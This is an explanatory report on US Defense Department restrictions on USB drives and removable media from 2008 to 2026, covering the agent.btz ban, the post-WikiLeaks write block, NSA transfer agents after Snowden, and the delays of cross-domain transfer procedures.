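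The cost is equally hard to determine. In April 2009 Strategic Command said that defending the department's networks had cost more than $100 million over the previous six months (Garamone, 2009, *Cyber Defense Cost Pentagon $100 Million in Six Months, Officials Say*). That period covers the worst of the infection, but the sum was for attacks and accidents of every kind. 6abc, a Philadelphia television station, reported that the Pentagon would not say how much of it was due to outside attacks.

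### The ban of November 2008

On 14 November 2008, Strategic Command ordered a halt to the use of USB drives and similar media. One global command with tens of thousands of users told its staff that it would disable every removable media port that night and restart every workstation. It added that the ban applied even if a port still worked in the morning. The Naval Postgraduate School in California told people to leave their computers on until further notice so it could scan them.

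The ban's scope varied across the military. BetaNews' *DoD responds to elderly worm by yanking removable media* quoted a Strategic Command memo, dated 15 November, that suspended memory sticks, thumb drives and camera memory cards on NIPRNet. Shachtman's (2008) *Under Worm Assault, Military Bans Disks, USB Drives* reported Army emails that also applied the suspension to SIPRNet and to everything from external hard drives to floppy disks. The Naval Postgraduate School's list of banned devices included music players, mobile phones and digital picture frames.

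The Marine Corps' ban differed in scope. Its order, *Immediate Discontinued Use of Removable Flash Media Storage and Memory Devices* (2008), banned flash media on NIPRNet, SIPRNet, JWICS and the NSA's own network, with no waivers or exceptions, but still allowed external hard disks. There was no obvious technical reason for the distinction, since a worm can copy itself to a portable hard disk as easily as to a memory stick.

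The Marine base at Twentynine Palms, California, set stricter rules than its own headquarters. According to *Media devices prohibited* (Blodgett, 2008), a hard drive that was already plugged in could stay, but nobody could unplug and reconnect it or use it to bring in data from elsewhere. The ban there covered even government computers with no network connection. If a scan detected someone using a flash drive, that person would lose the computer and the account and might face further action. To save files people needed for work, the base set up four stations in a classroom where security staff could copy them from the drives to CDs, the only portable media the base now accepted.

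In 2010, Shachtman suggested a simpler remedy, turning off autorun. This would have stopped the worm from starting by itself while letting people keep their drives, although it would not have protected a user who opened an infected file by hand. But administrators would have had to change and check the setting on millions of computers, and Strategic Command did not know where they all were. It could send commanders an order banning the drives in a day, but the ban depended on everyone obeying it, and according to the memo that BetaNews quoted, compliance and enforcement would be "challenging".

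### Working without USB drives

The ban was mostly an annoyance in well-connected offices, but it was a serious problem in the field, where troops often had little bandwidth, considered the networks unreliable, and used portable storage instead. Many officers in Iraq and Afghanistan wore drives loaded with important information on cords around their necks. Defence officials admitted to the Los Angeles Times that the ban made it harder to share information in the war zones. Nakashima called the ban the most controversial order of the operation and described a backlash among officers in the field, many of whom had relied on the drives to download combat imagery or share after-action reports.

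These accounts show that the department banned its most convenient way of moving files during two wars, before it had a replacement that worked as well where connections were poor. None of them includes a measured delay or a mission that failed for lack of a drive.

Beemer acknowledged in December 2008 that going without the drives was "a major headache", but he put much of the blame on users. Government-issued drives came with protections, he wrote, but users had frequently bypassed them "just to save a few seconds of effort". They had also plugged personal drives into government computers, which helped let dangerous code in. His commentary was meant to encourage better habits, so it gives no figures and doesn't describe the protections. It is still unusually frank for a statement from the Army's own security office.

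People still had that motive after the ban. AFCENT, the Air Force command for the Middle East, reported that people at one deployed unit connected forbidden USB devices 24 times in January, 11 times in March, 17 times in June and 4 times in August of a single year. Major Jeffrey Thompson, who commanded the unit's communications squadron, complained of "an overt disregard for network security". He also said that violations rose whenever many personnel changed over, which suggests that many offenders were newcomers who had not yet learned the local rules or did not believe anyone enforced them. These figures include only the violations that the squadron caught. Each time it caught one, it assumed that the computer was infected and took it off the network.

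In November 2009, Eielson Air Force Base's *Eeislon takes a hard stance on USB drive use* reminded personnel in Alaska that the ban included cameras, phones and iPods. Some people may have broken the rule because they didn't think of these devices as storage. Someone who plugged a phone into a military computer to charge it was connecting a memory device, even if no files were transferred.

### The photographers' workaround

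The ban was particularly difficult for photographers because nearly every digital camera stores pictures on a flash memory card. Ferrero (2010), in *Flash media ban still in effect, cyber defense group softens mission impact*, describes the approved workaround offered by Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's transport aircraft. Photographers downloaded official pictures from the card to a computer with no network connection, saved them to a CD, and transferred them from the CD to a networked computer.

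Ferrero's reason was that programs on a flash drive could load immediately, before antivirus software could scan them, whereas CDs and external hard drives did nothing until the user opened a file. That was not generally true of Windows, where Autorun also worked with CDs. In November 2008, StrategyPage had reported that worms of this kind copied themselves to rewritable CDs and DVDs as well as memory sticks. StrategyPage is not a strong source on malware, but such copying was possible.

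The procedure still gave useful protection. Suppose a photographer's memory card had picked up agent.btz from a home computer. The worm might infect the unconnected computer, but it could then spread only by getting onto the CD. If the photographer burned ten pictures to an ordinary recordable disc and closed it, the disc would normally hold only those pictures. A rewritable disc was riskier because the computer could keep adding files to it. Malicious code could also be designed to add itself to the files waiting to be burned.

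The workaround also kept the memory card away from the network computer, so the computer could not write to it and Agent.btz could not use it to collect information about the network and carry it out. This advantage would disappear if someone took the CD back and reused it.

The extra computer left two weaknesses. Malicious code hidden inside a picture file would arrive on the CD with the picture, and only a scan could catch it. The unconnected computer was a poor place for that scan if its antivirus software was out of date. It would also receive cards from many photographers' cameras and could pass a worm from one card to the next. Those cards might then go into computers at home or in another office.

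So the detour was a sensible defence against the immediate threat, a worm that copied itself automatically to flash drives, but a much weaker one against a deliberate attack through the pictures. It also meant copying every set of pictures twice. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Polley, deputy chief of operations in the command's communications directorate, said his colleagues had devised different workarounds for different people. He also took the danger seriously at home, where his family had put its flash drives away in a drawer.

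### The limited return of February 2010

By October 2009 the Navy's chief information officer was writing publicly about a team looking for ways to bring the drives back, according to Route Fifty's *DOD lifts ban on USB drives* (2010). On 12 February 2010, Strategic Command issued an order allowing some flash media again under strict conditions. The order was reported in headlines as the end of the ban, but Robert Schrier, an official at the task force responsible for the networks, told Kenyon in *Permission Granted for Some Removable Media*, "We did not repeal the previous ban."

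Under the new rule, people could use a flash drive only for operational missions, and only as a last resort when no authorised network could do the job. The government had to buy, own and inventory the drive. Staff had to scan it for malicious software, and the computer had to meet the new security requirements. Personal drives remained forbidden, and nobody could put a government drive into a private computer without permission. Schrier said that a compliant computer would immediately block an unauthorised drive. He didn't expect anyone who read the policy to be enthusiastic about it.

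Units in Iraq and Afghanistan had priority. Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, the deputy head of Strategic Command, said his staff had put together small kits of hardware and software for them (Garamone, 2010, *Military eases thumb drive, flash media bans*). The kits included scans and filters to let only the intended file cross, which directly addressed the way agent.btz had spread. The department would also check randomly chosen users and drives. It had meanwhile sped up the installation of the Host Based Security System (HBSS), workstation software that can block removable media and report attempts to use it.

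Manufacturers were offering encrypted drives to meet the new requirements. One model combined encryption with virus protection and could check the user's military identity card. Defense One doubted that the services would adopt such products quickly, since they had not yet finished encrypting the data on their portable computers.

Each service and command could decide whether to allow flash media, and individual commanders could still forbid it in their units. Mauney thought some would, because people had "trained themselves" to move information in other ways during the ban. One of those ways was burning CDs. Manning used a CD to copy classified files in 2009 and 2010, according to emptywheel's *DOD, in 2015, after Next Big Leak* (2013), so a ban on flash drives did not stop her.

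The Army kept its ban until it could be sure that its networks were properly configured and that people were using only approved drives. The Air Force kept its ban until it had written its own procedures. Hoggatt (2010), in *Thumb drives, flash media still prohibited on Air Force network*, quoted Major General Michael Basla, vice commander of Air Force Space Command, as saying that the threats behind the original ban "have not disappeared". His colleague Lieutenant Colonel Donovan Routsis worried that airmen would hear about the new order, buy a USB drive and start using it. He said that would still be against the rules even after the Air Force had a policy.

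## The ban on writing to media after WikiLeaks, 2010 to 2016

The 2008 ban on USB drives was meant to keep out malicious code, and staff could still move files on CDs. *GWOT- Global War on Thumb Drives*, an undated notice by Boutte from a deployed Air Force wing, quotes a sergeant reminding staff to scan the discs for viruses first. Scanning does not stop someone from copying secret documents onto a clean disc, as Chelsea Manning did in Iraq in 2009 and 2010. After WikiLeaks began publishing the files in July 2010, the Pentagon's main worry about removable media became people using it to take secrets out.

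### Burning discs in Iraq

Manning was an intelligence analyst with a brigade of the Army's 10th Mountain Division. She worked nights in a secure room, searching reports of past attacks for patterns that might help predict the next ones. Chief Warrant Officer Joshua Ehresman, who was responsible for the office's intelligence products, described how the office worked at her court-martial. His testimony appears in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *United States vs. PFC Bradley E. Manning* (2013), an unofficial transcript.

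Ehresman said that analysts commonly burned classified files to CDs, including files from SIPRNet, and that they had permission to do so. Maps and other products were often too big to email, so staff carried them by hand to each other and to their Iraqi counterparts. The discs also served as backups, because the analysts' computers crashed constantly, Manning's at least once a day, and analysts could lose their files in a crash. Downloading a single item again took from 20 minutes to five hours. The office had no rules about what analysts could put on a disc, and they didn't always label the discs they made.

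The defence called Ehresman as a witness, and its lawyer had an obvious interest in making the burning of discs look normal. But Ehresman's testimony reflected badly on his own office. He also said that nobody directly replaced the night shift's officer when he moved on, and that a specialist, a junior enlisted soldier, ended up supervising the shift.

Manning used the same method to steal files for WikiLeaks. In online chats published by Wired, she described copying them to a CD marked as Lady Gaga's music (Rashid, 2010, *WikiLeaks Disclosures Prompt Defense Department Ban on USB Drives*). In February 2013 she pleaded guilty to one charge as written and to lesser versions of nine others, and denied 12 more (O'Brien, 2013, *Pfc. Bradley E. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry*). A court-martial convicted her that July of offences including Espionage Act violations, and sentenced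 her to 35 years (The Black Vault, *Bradley Manning Espionage Case*).

At a hearing in March 2011, senators wanted to know how an Army private could copy so much without anyone noticing. Senator Susan Collins put the total at about 260,000 State Department cables and 90,000 intelligence reports, and pointed out that her credit card company could detect an unusual charge almost instantly. *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' record of the hearing, includes her exchange with Thomas Ferguson, the Pentagon intelligence official.

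"We took a risk," Ferguson told her. He said many agencies in the United States had closed their computers' media ports a decade or more earlier, but in the war zones the priority was speed. Troops there could download material from SIPRNet and carry it to other networks, including those of coalition partners. When Manning was copying files, about 40% of the systems in the United States had HBSS, which can block removable media. None in the war zones had it, because the computers there were a "cobbled together" mixture and each kind needed separate work. Ferguson also admitted that the department had focused mostly on intruders from outside.

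Another senator, Scott Brown, assumed that Manning had used a thumb drive. Ferguson corrected him, saying, "Oddly enough, the thumb drives have been shut off for some time."

Removable media were only part of the problem. SIPRNet users also had access to State Department cables, many of which had nothing to do with Iraq. The State Department had provided that access because the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies had asked for it and paid for the work. After the leak, the State Department withdrew its cable database from SIPRNet but kept sending cables to other agencies by other routes.

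### Two reviews and order 10-133

On 12 August 2010, about two weeks after the first WikiLeaks release, Defense Secretary Robert Gates commissioned two internal reviews. The Pentagon's intelligence office examined the department's information security policy, while the Joint Staff looked at how units in forward areas handled classified information. Takai and Ferguson later summarised the findings for the Senate. Forward units had an "over-reliance" on removable media, and the department had limited ability to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks. It also needed to define who was responsible for dealing with insider threats and improve how it reported security incidents.

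Ehresman's testimony suggests that his analysts burned discs largely because email couldn't carry their files and their computers kept failing. Neither problem appears in the findings that Takai and Ferguson listed, and the term "over-reliance" suggests a bad habit instead.

Both reviews recommended making it impossible to take large amounts of data off SIPRNet. The reviewers judged the effect on operations acceptable if a small number of computers could still write to removable media under strict controls.

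US Cyber Command turned the recommendation into Communications Tasking Order 10-133 on 27 November 2010, at about the time WikiLeaks began releasing the State Department cables. The order required every defence organisation to immediately disable writing to removable media by default on all its SIPRNet machines. The Army's Information Technology Agency did so on 8 December for the systems it managed, according to its notice to users.

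The Air Force issued its own, broader version on 3 December, signed by Major General Richard Webber, who commanded the service's network operations. Shachtman (2010) obtained the order and reported it in *Military Bans Disks, Threatens Courts-Martial to Stop New Leaks*. The order required airmen to stop using removable media on SIPRNet, even on stand-alone machines, and to suspend all transfers that depended on such media. Those who disobeyed risked a court-martial under Article 92 of military law, which covers failure to obey orders and dereliction of duty.

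Webber also acknowledged in the order that users would have trouble moving data they needed for operations, which "could impede timeliness on mission execution". Security orders don't usually state their drawbacks so plainly, though this one didn't estimate how long the delays would be. Poor connections still often made a disc the easiest way to move data, and someone who worked on the networks complained to Shachtman, "Now they're taking away our hammers." Other insiders complained instead that the department had done surprisingly little since the leak and that the general feeling was "business as usual".

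### How the control worked

Suppose that in 2011 an analyst on SIPRNet had to get a large map to a coalition partner whose computer was on another network. Before the order, the analyst could have burned the map to a disc at an ordinary desk. After it, the Device Control Module, the part of HBSS that governs drives and ports, usually blocked the burner from writing. On machines without HBSS, administrators uninstalled the disc-burning software, removed the drive, or changed the computer's settings to block external devices.

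Unlike these cruder methods, HBSS also reported blocked attempts and, on machines with permission to write, each write operation as it happened. Copying thousands of files would therefore leave a record, but this would help only if someone reviewed it. Rashid reported that HBSS covered about 60% of SIPRNet in late 2010, and Takai and Ferguson expected to finish installing it in June 2011. Meanwhile, the Defense Security Service told contractors without HBSS to test each block and track by hand which computers had a block.

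An office that still needed to write to discs had to request an exception. The Information Technology Agency required the names of the people and machines involved, and only its executive director could approve them. On the WHS form of April 2011, the requester must identify the computer, its location, and the serial number of any external drive, and explain in writing why the mission requires the exception. Under the form's instructions, a request without a justification will be rejected. For a single transfer to a less classified network, the requester must also state, in a separate part of the form, how a denial would affect the mission. A collection of those answers would be useful evidence of how the ban affected missions.

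Contractors had more to do. Under the Defense Security Service's checklist, a company first had to halt all transfers from SIPRNet immediately, until the service approved its new procedures. It then needed a letter from its government customer accepting the risk and authorising particular employees to copy data, and a new letter whenever another employee needed permission. For every document it transferred, it had to log the time, subject, type and size, who requested it, who copied it and which computer they used. If it planned to use flash media, it also had to install a scanning tool from the NSA. Finally, it had to apply to have its whole system accredited again.

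Even with an exception, the analyst might not have been able to copy the map alone. Takai and Ferguson gave "designated kiosks with two-person controls" as an example of the strict conditions on machines that could still write to media. A kiosk is a shared computer that an organisation sets aside for transfers, and two people have to take part in each one. Under this rule, Manning would have needed a colleague who either helped or failed to notice. But neither official explained what the second person had to check. Someone who watches 200 files go onto a disc without opening any of them cannot confirm that the transfer is harmless.

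Senator Joseph Lieberman, the committee's chairman, asked whether the new security would slow operations against terrorist networks. Those operations sometimes depended on using information from one raid within the hour. Ferguson replied that with kiosks and the two-person rule "we can still move at the same speed". He gave no measurements, and the order was less than four months old. Perhaps he meant that operations as a whole could keep up. An individual analyst must have needed longer to find a colleague and walk to a shared machine than to burn a disc at the desk.

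### About 26,000 machines

Takai told the Senate that the machines that could still write to removable media, about 12% of the total, were largely in deployed areas. According to a Federal Times report on the hearing, reposted by Vulners, she put the total at about 220,000 computers with access to SIPRNet, which would mean about 26,400 could still write. The total is in neither her written statement nor the transcript of her spoken testimony, so this estimate depends on one news report. It is still better than assuming one machine per user, which gives roughly twice as many.

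The 26,400 exempt machines averaged about 13 for each of SIPRNet's roughly 2,000 locations, but many were concentrated in the war zones. That was where reviewers had found too much reliance on removable media, where Manning had copied her files, and where HBSS had been hardest to install. The war zones also had the worst connections and the most need to pass files to allies, so there were probably good reasons for the exceptions. The order still stopped roughly seven in eight SIPRNet machines from writing to discs, and most of the blocked machines had software that would report an attempt.

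### Malware on approved drives

Order 10-133 restricted copying from SIPRNet, but approved media could still carry malicious code into systems elsewhere. In September 2011 the Air Force found malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely flew Predator and Reaper drones. According to the Air Force's statement in Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, the malware was on portable hard drives "approved for transferring information between systems".

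Press reports had described a program that recorded every keystroke pilots made while flying missions over Afghanistan. The Air Force said the malware stole log-in details but did not record keystrokes. It also said the malware was on a stand-alone support network and had not affected drone operations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Force says drone computer virus poses ‘no threat’* (2011), the infected system ran backup power supplies, environmental controls and workstations, and was separate from the flight controls. The newspaper also reported that officials had not responded to reports that the virus was still at Creech.

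It is less clear how the malware reached the drives. F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011) said that it had "possibly" spread through flash media from a public network. A communications squadron in Wyoming wrote the notice to discourage the use of USB drives. The notice linked to a Wired article for details and repeated the keystroke claim after the Air Force had denied it. General Robert Kehler, the head of Strategic Command, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Treating a Virus* that he thought the virus had probably come in when somebody changed a hard drive by hand, but the investigation was not finished. The safest conclusion is only that officially approved drives carried the malware.

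The Wyoming squadron's notice is a more reliable source on the squadron's own computers. In it, the squadron complained that many people were still connecting unauthorised USB devices nearly three years after the first ban. The Air Force's network centre had started sending the base their names, along with the device, the computer and the time. A first offender had seven days to repeat an online security course. A second offence meant a report to the commander, 14 days without an account, and individual training. These penalties applied to flash media on Air Force computers in general, whereas Webber's threat of a court-martial concerned SIPRNet. They were also more believable, because the Air Force was unlikely to court-martial everyone who connected a phone.

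### Snowden and the NSA's transfer agents

Limiting copying to people with exceptions reduces the risk only if those people are trustworthy or monitored. Monitoring was uneven across agencies. In written answers to the Senate, reported by Secrecy News (2012), Takai and Ferguson said that military commands were now monitoring SIPRNet and that awareness of this would deter "willful mischief". Corin Stone, an official in the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, told the committee that the FBI and CIA had robust programmes for tracking what their users looked at, while several other agencies, including the NSA, were still "maturing" theirs.

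President Obama signed an executive order in October 2011 to better protect classified information across the government. The Markle Foundation called the order a direct response to the WikiLeaks breach, and officials said it would speed up work that included better detection and restrictions on removable media.

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from the NSA, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), which refers to him only as a contractor in Hawaii. Snowden was a system administrator, with special permissions to configure and maintain computers. The public version of the report says only that he used "various techniques." Sophos, a security company, wrote that he tricked colleagues into giving him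 their credentials, but this remains an allegation.

The write block in order 10-133 applied to SIPRNet, and Snowden took his documents from the NSA's systems, so his copying doesn't show that the block failed. It did test whether an organisation can safely give a trusted minority the permissions it denies to everyone else. Administrators are the hardest case because they maintain the machines and their settings, so they may be able to lift a restriction that would stop an ordinary user.

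In June 2013 the NSA began a programme of 40 measures called Secure-the-Net, which FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) linked to Snowden. One measure was to reduce the number of data transfer agents. The agency's director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34. Congress then required the Pentagon's inspector general to check.

The auditors chose seven measures they considered especially important and visited four sites between January and July 2016. They found that the NSA had carried out two measures effectively and two in part. It had failed on the other three, which were using software to monitor administrators and other privileged users, reducing the number of those users, and reducing the number of transfer agents.

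The Department of Defense Inspector General reported that the NSA had kept its list of transfer agents by hand before the leak, and that the list had become corrupted in the preceding months. The agency therefore didn't know how many people could legally copy its data to removable media. Officials estimated a number afterwards but admitted they could not substantiate it.

In January 2014 the NSA started over and required everyone who wanted the permission to apply for it, which was a sensible way to find out who needed it. By March it had received fewer applications than the old estimate, so it recorded a reduction and declared the measure complete. The number of approved agents then rose steadily over the next 12 months. The redacted report does not give the numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how large the rise was.

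Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes a New York Times account saying that the NSA had failed to "meaningfully reduce" the number of people who could download and transfer top secret data. The inspector general said more bluntly that the NSA "did not reduce" the number of transfer agents. There is no reliable figure from before the leak, so it is impossible to know whether there were more agents in 2015 than in 2013. But the NSA could not demonstrate a reduction, and the number of agents grew after it had reported one.

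The NSA had a similar problem with its privileged users. Officials no longer had the spreadsheet they had used to count them. They removed the special permissions from only some of these users and made them reapply with a justification. The number of privileged users then rose continually until May 2016. The auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, which weakened the rule that two people had to be present to enter a data centre.

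The NSA said that its needs changed daily and that it had made extensive progress in a short time, which it called "a good news story". Its deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the work on transfer agents was meant to overhaul how the agency vetted them, not to reduce their number. This defence has some merit, since after 2014 the agency at least had a current list of people whose requests somebody had considered, and the number may have risen because the work required it. But the stated purpose of the measure was to reduce the number, and the NSA had told Congress that most of the programme was complete. The same official acknowledged that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing particular risks and planning how to deal with them.

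### The same five checks in 2013 and 2026

The Pentagon turned order 10-133 into an item on the checklist that inspectors use for physical and procedural security. STIG Viewer (2013) reproduces the version of 11 July 2013, issued a few weeks after Snowden's first disclosures. STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026) has the version of 17 June 2026. Inspectors make the same five checks in both:

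1. Every SIPRNet machine blocks writing to removable media by default.
2. Only the HBSS Device Control Module can lift the block, and only with specific approval.
3. The authorizing official has approved each person who transfers data from SIPRNet.
4. The security manager keeps a list of those people.
5. The office has written procedures for removable media, which the authorizing official has approved.

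The differences are small. Two of the officials have new job titles, and the later version cites order 10-133A, evidently a revision of the original order. Both versions rate a failure as medium severity. Both also apply in war zones if the unit works from a fixed facility, as Manning's did, and make an exception only for urgent short-term operations or emergencies where no such facility is available.

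A Pentagon memo of 28 November 2010, which Rashid quoted, called the disabling of write access a "temporary technical solution". More than 15 years later, write access is still disabled by default on SIPRNet.

None of the five checks covers how many people are on the list, how many files they move, or whether the list has grown since the last inspection, so an office can pass with three transfer agents or with 300. The NSA's old list would presumably have failed the fourth check once it became corrupted, but the new list could have grown every month without failing any check.

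## Approved transfer between networks and its delays, 2010 to 2026

Once most SIPRNet machines could no longer write to discs, there were two lawful ways to move a file electronically to another network. Users could ask a data transfer agent to carry it across on removable media, or they could use a cross-domain solution if their organisation had one that accepted that kind of file.

The *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020), written for companies that do classified work, gives the most detailed public instructions for transfer agents. Military organisations have their own procedures, so the steps vary. The 2020 edition is version 2.1. Neto's *Best Practices for Obtaining & Maintaining an Authorized Information System*, a later briefing for contractors' security managers, names version 2.2 as their primary guide.

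### Taking a map up

If the analyst who wanted an unclassified road map on a Secret system works for a contractor, the analyst asks a transfer agent, whom the company must have trained and appointed in writing. DCSA tells companies to keep the number of agents to a minimum, so there may be only one or two in the building. The agent logs the date, the requester, the file's name, format and classification, the source and destination systems, and the number of copies.

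The agent downloads the map to a disc on the unclassified computer and scans the disc for malware, then takes it to the classified system and scans it again before copying the file. DCSA recommends using scanners from two vendors where possible, presumably because one may detect malware that the other misses.

The agent also has to test that the classified computer can't write to the disc. If it can, the disc counts as Secret from then on. This guards against spyware such as USBCulprit.

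The second scan has a weakness because it runs on the classified system, after the disc has been inserted. If autorun was on and the first scanner had missed a worm like agent.btz, the worm could already be running when the second scan begins. A separate scanning computer that belongs to neither network would be safer, but it would add another machine to maintain and another stop for the transfer agent.

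### Taking a report down

Transferring the analyst's two-page report for the relief agency takes far more work. DCSA calls this an assured file transfer. The authorizing official must already have approved the procedure and the file formats, and the log must include the reason the mission needs the transfer. Two authorized people must be present throughout, much as at the SIPRNet kiosks, and the log lists both names.

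The agent starts with a new, unused disc. They create an empty folder and put only the report in it, which makes it harder to copy another file by accident. Before anyone reviews the file, the agent usually converts it to one of the five permitted formats, which for a report means plain text.

Many documents need a review in the program that created them. In Word, the reviewer turns on the display of hidden text and tracked changes, then goes through the comments, footnotes, file properties, and the headers and footers of every section. The reviewer removes most embedded objects, because a chart pasted from a spreadsheet can include the underlying data. On a slide, the reviewer presses the tab key to select each object in turn. If an outline appears around nothing visible, the reviewer moves the object or changes its colour until it can be seen, or deletes it. As an exception to the usual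 order, the agent converts slides to pictures only after the review, because conversion merges the layers and nobody can then remove a secret caption separately.

The reviewer who judges the content must read every file and consider whether the files reveal more together than separately. For example, ten lists of passable roads might each be harmless, but comparing their dates might show where a unit was about to move. The reviewer must also check file names, since they could contain the name of an operation.

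After the review, the agent copies the report to the disc, write-protects the disc, lists its contents, compares the copy with the original, and labels the disc. The relief agency receives two pages of unformatted text. If the analyst had included a map, it would arrive as a separate picture.

Spreadsheets and databases must be converted to plain text before transfer. DCSA generally forbids moving a compiled program to a lower-classification network, so the company must review the source code, transfer it as text, and rebuild the program on the other side. Reviewers usually can't tell what a compiled program or compressed archive contains without intensive technical analysis, and DCSA assumes the file is classified until that analysis is done.

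Moving the report on paper is much simpler. Printing it and having an expert review it doesn't count as an assured file transfer, and DCSA acknowledges that printing "eliminates the vulnerabilities associated with electronic media". For two pages, printing and retyping would probably be the quickest lawful route.

Australia adds automated checks to its manual transfer process. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), anyone exporting files from Secret or Top Secret systems must validate digital signatures and search all text for keywords. Files that fail a check go into quarantine until someone reviews them. A keyword search will find a classification header left in by mistake, but will probably miss secret information described in ordinary words.

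### How a cross-domain solution works

This method could not carry live drone video or a stream of aircraft positions. A cross-domain solution handles such traffic automatically. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), explains that a cross-domain solution connects classification levels that are normally closed to each other, allows only a few services through, and never simply forwards network traffic. A firewall, by contrast, usually connects networks at the same classification level and blocks unwanted traffic.

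A system on SIPRNet might send an aircraft's position to an unclassified display through a cross-domain solution, which ends the network connection and extracts the message's content. Filters check the content, a one-way link carries it across, and equipment on the far side starts a new connection to deliver it. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, a manufacturer's guide, describes ending and restarting the connection in this way as a feature of one-way transfer.

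The one-way link may be a data diode. In a typical design, an optical fibre has only a transmitter at the sending end and only a receiver at the other. No software error can reverse the flow, because the hardware needed to send data back is missing. Ordinary network connections depend on replies, so equipment on the sending side has to generate them itself. It also receives no confirmation from the far side that a message arrived.

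A diode controls the direction of a transfer but not its content, so the filters still matter. If the diode sends data up to the high side, malicious code can still enter, though it can't use that link to send data back. If it sends data down, an attacker on the low side can't use the link to send commands up, but a careless or dishonest user can still send secrets down.

An aircraft position is easy to filter because every part of the message has a fixed form. The latitude, for example, must be a number between −90 and 90, so a filter can reject anything else. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires several automatic checks on exports of this kind, including the security marking, format, size, keywords and unexpected attachments. It also requires logging of each transfer and monitoring for unusual patterns of use, which might reveal someone sending far more than their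 job requires. But free text is difficult to check automatically, the agency warns, so a person would still need to read the analyst's report on roads.

Manufacturers build human review into their products. Forcepoint tells buyers to look for two independent filters for each type of data, so that a flaw in one doesn't let a bad file through, and for reliable human review of transfers from higher to lower classification networks. A report can therefore still wait for a reviewer even when the cross-domain solution can transfer it almost instantly.

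According to Adam, the most widely deployed cross-domain solutions only give access. They send a user's keystrokes and mouse movements to the lower network and return a picture of its screen.

### Approval under Instruction 8540.01

Instruction 8540.01, the Department of Defense's 2015 policy on cross-domain transfers, requires an organisation to start with its own cross-domain support office. That office may conclude that no connection is needed. If one is needed, the organisation must use an existing shared service where that is suitable. Otherwise it can consider using another organisation's installation, buying a product from an approved list called the baseline, or developing something new.

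A product needs a laboratory assessment to get onto the baseline. Each installation then needs a test at the site, because a sound product can be badly configured. The organisation also needs two approvals. Its authorizing official must permit the system to operate, and a department-wide risk committee, or a working group acting for it, must permit the connection between the networks. The second approval adds delay, but it is justified because a bad connection to SIPRNet endangers everyone on that network, and a local commander who wants a faster link bears only a small part of the risk.

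The NSA sets the technical requirements, which it calls Raise the Bar. An NSA office maintains them and oversees the testing programme, according to the agency's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The office began work in 2017 and gained formal status in February 2019. Adam explains that it revises the requirements every year to address new threats and newly discovered flaws, and that they apply to every cross-domain solution the US government operates.

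When a manufacturer changes a product, the laboratory tests the changes. If it finds problems, the manufacturer fixes them and the laboratory tests the fixes. This should catch a patch that accidentally introduces a vulnerability, but it also delays some improvements. Owners must keep patching the equipment throughout its life and renew its accreditation every year.

Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* welcomed the tougher requirements but predicted that they would affect cost, performance and operating procedures, and that some vendors would leave the market. Owl had a commercial reason to support the requirements because they favour the one-way equipment it sells, so its acknowledgement of their drawbacks is more credible.

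### Public figures on delay

Adam tells programme managers to expect a new cross-domain solution to take at least two to five years to build and to cost millions of dollars. These figures are worst-case planning advice, not an average of past projects. Buying a solution from the baseline is usually fastest, and modifying one is generally quicker than building a new one.

The laboratory assessment alone can take months. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that its X-ARBITOR transfer system joined the baseline after "months" of assessment under Raise the Bar, but gave no exact number.

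Department of Defense Instruction 8540.01 allows a decision within 24 to 48 hours when a mission urgently needs a connection. The chair of the working group can grant interim approval if nobody objects, and the full review follows later. The department can therefore shorten the procedure when it accepts more risk, but it doesn't state how often the provision has been used.

There is no public figure for the usual time to approve an existing product at a new site, the time to move a software update or a batch of data from the open internet up to a classified network, or the wait for a transfer agent. DCSA calls manual transfers between security levels "time consuming, labor intensive" but does not say how long they take.

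Offices may not know how long their users wait for transfers. DCSA requires them to log the date of each transfer, but not separate times for the request and its completion, so even a complete log may not show whether a user waited ten minutes or ten days. Recording both times would take little effort and would provide the most useful missing evidence on the subject.

### Discs and bricks for the F-35

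The use of hand-carried data with the F-35 fighter is well documented, but there is little information about delay. The aircraft's logistics system, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), handles maintenance, spare parts and mission planning. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2016) draws on 17 focus groups with about 120 users at five sites. Pilots at one site said they had to use compact discs to move classified information from the aircraft into the classified network because the system didn't transmit it automatically. They considered this a security risk.

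The pilots' account is good evidence that people carried discs at one site in 2015 or 2016, but it doesn't show how common this was or how much time it took. The auditors warned that the focus groups might not represent all users. They did not describe the discs as a breach of the rules, and nobody alleged theft.

GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) describes another removable medium besides discs, a portable memory device nicknamed the "brick". Pilots use it to load mission plans into the aircraft, and it stores data during the flight that staff download afterwards. ALIS keeps classified and unclassified data on separate servers throughout the system, at the squadron, national and central levels.

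ALIS wasted a great deal of time, but the published figures would be misleading as estimates of the delay caused by an air gap. They concern unreliable data, which would cause the same trouble on a single network. Users at one location estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking information by hand because they didn't trust the system's data. One location also reported that its aircraft had been grounded for 9,262 hours in a year, or 9% of possible flight hours, while waiting for the contractor to resolve problems, mostly missing or inaccurate parts records.

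The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, was similarly critical of ALIS in its fiscal 2019 assessment. It called the system "inefficient and cumbersome to use" and reported that it still needed numerous workarounds. DOT&E mainly blamed poor design and unreliable data, and did not report how long it took to carry a file by hand.

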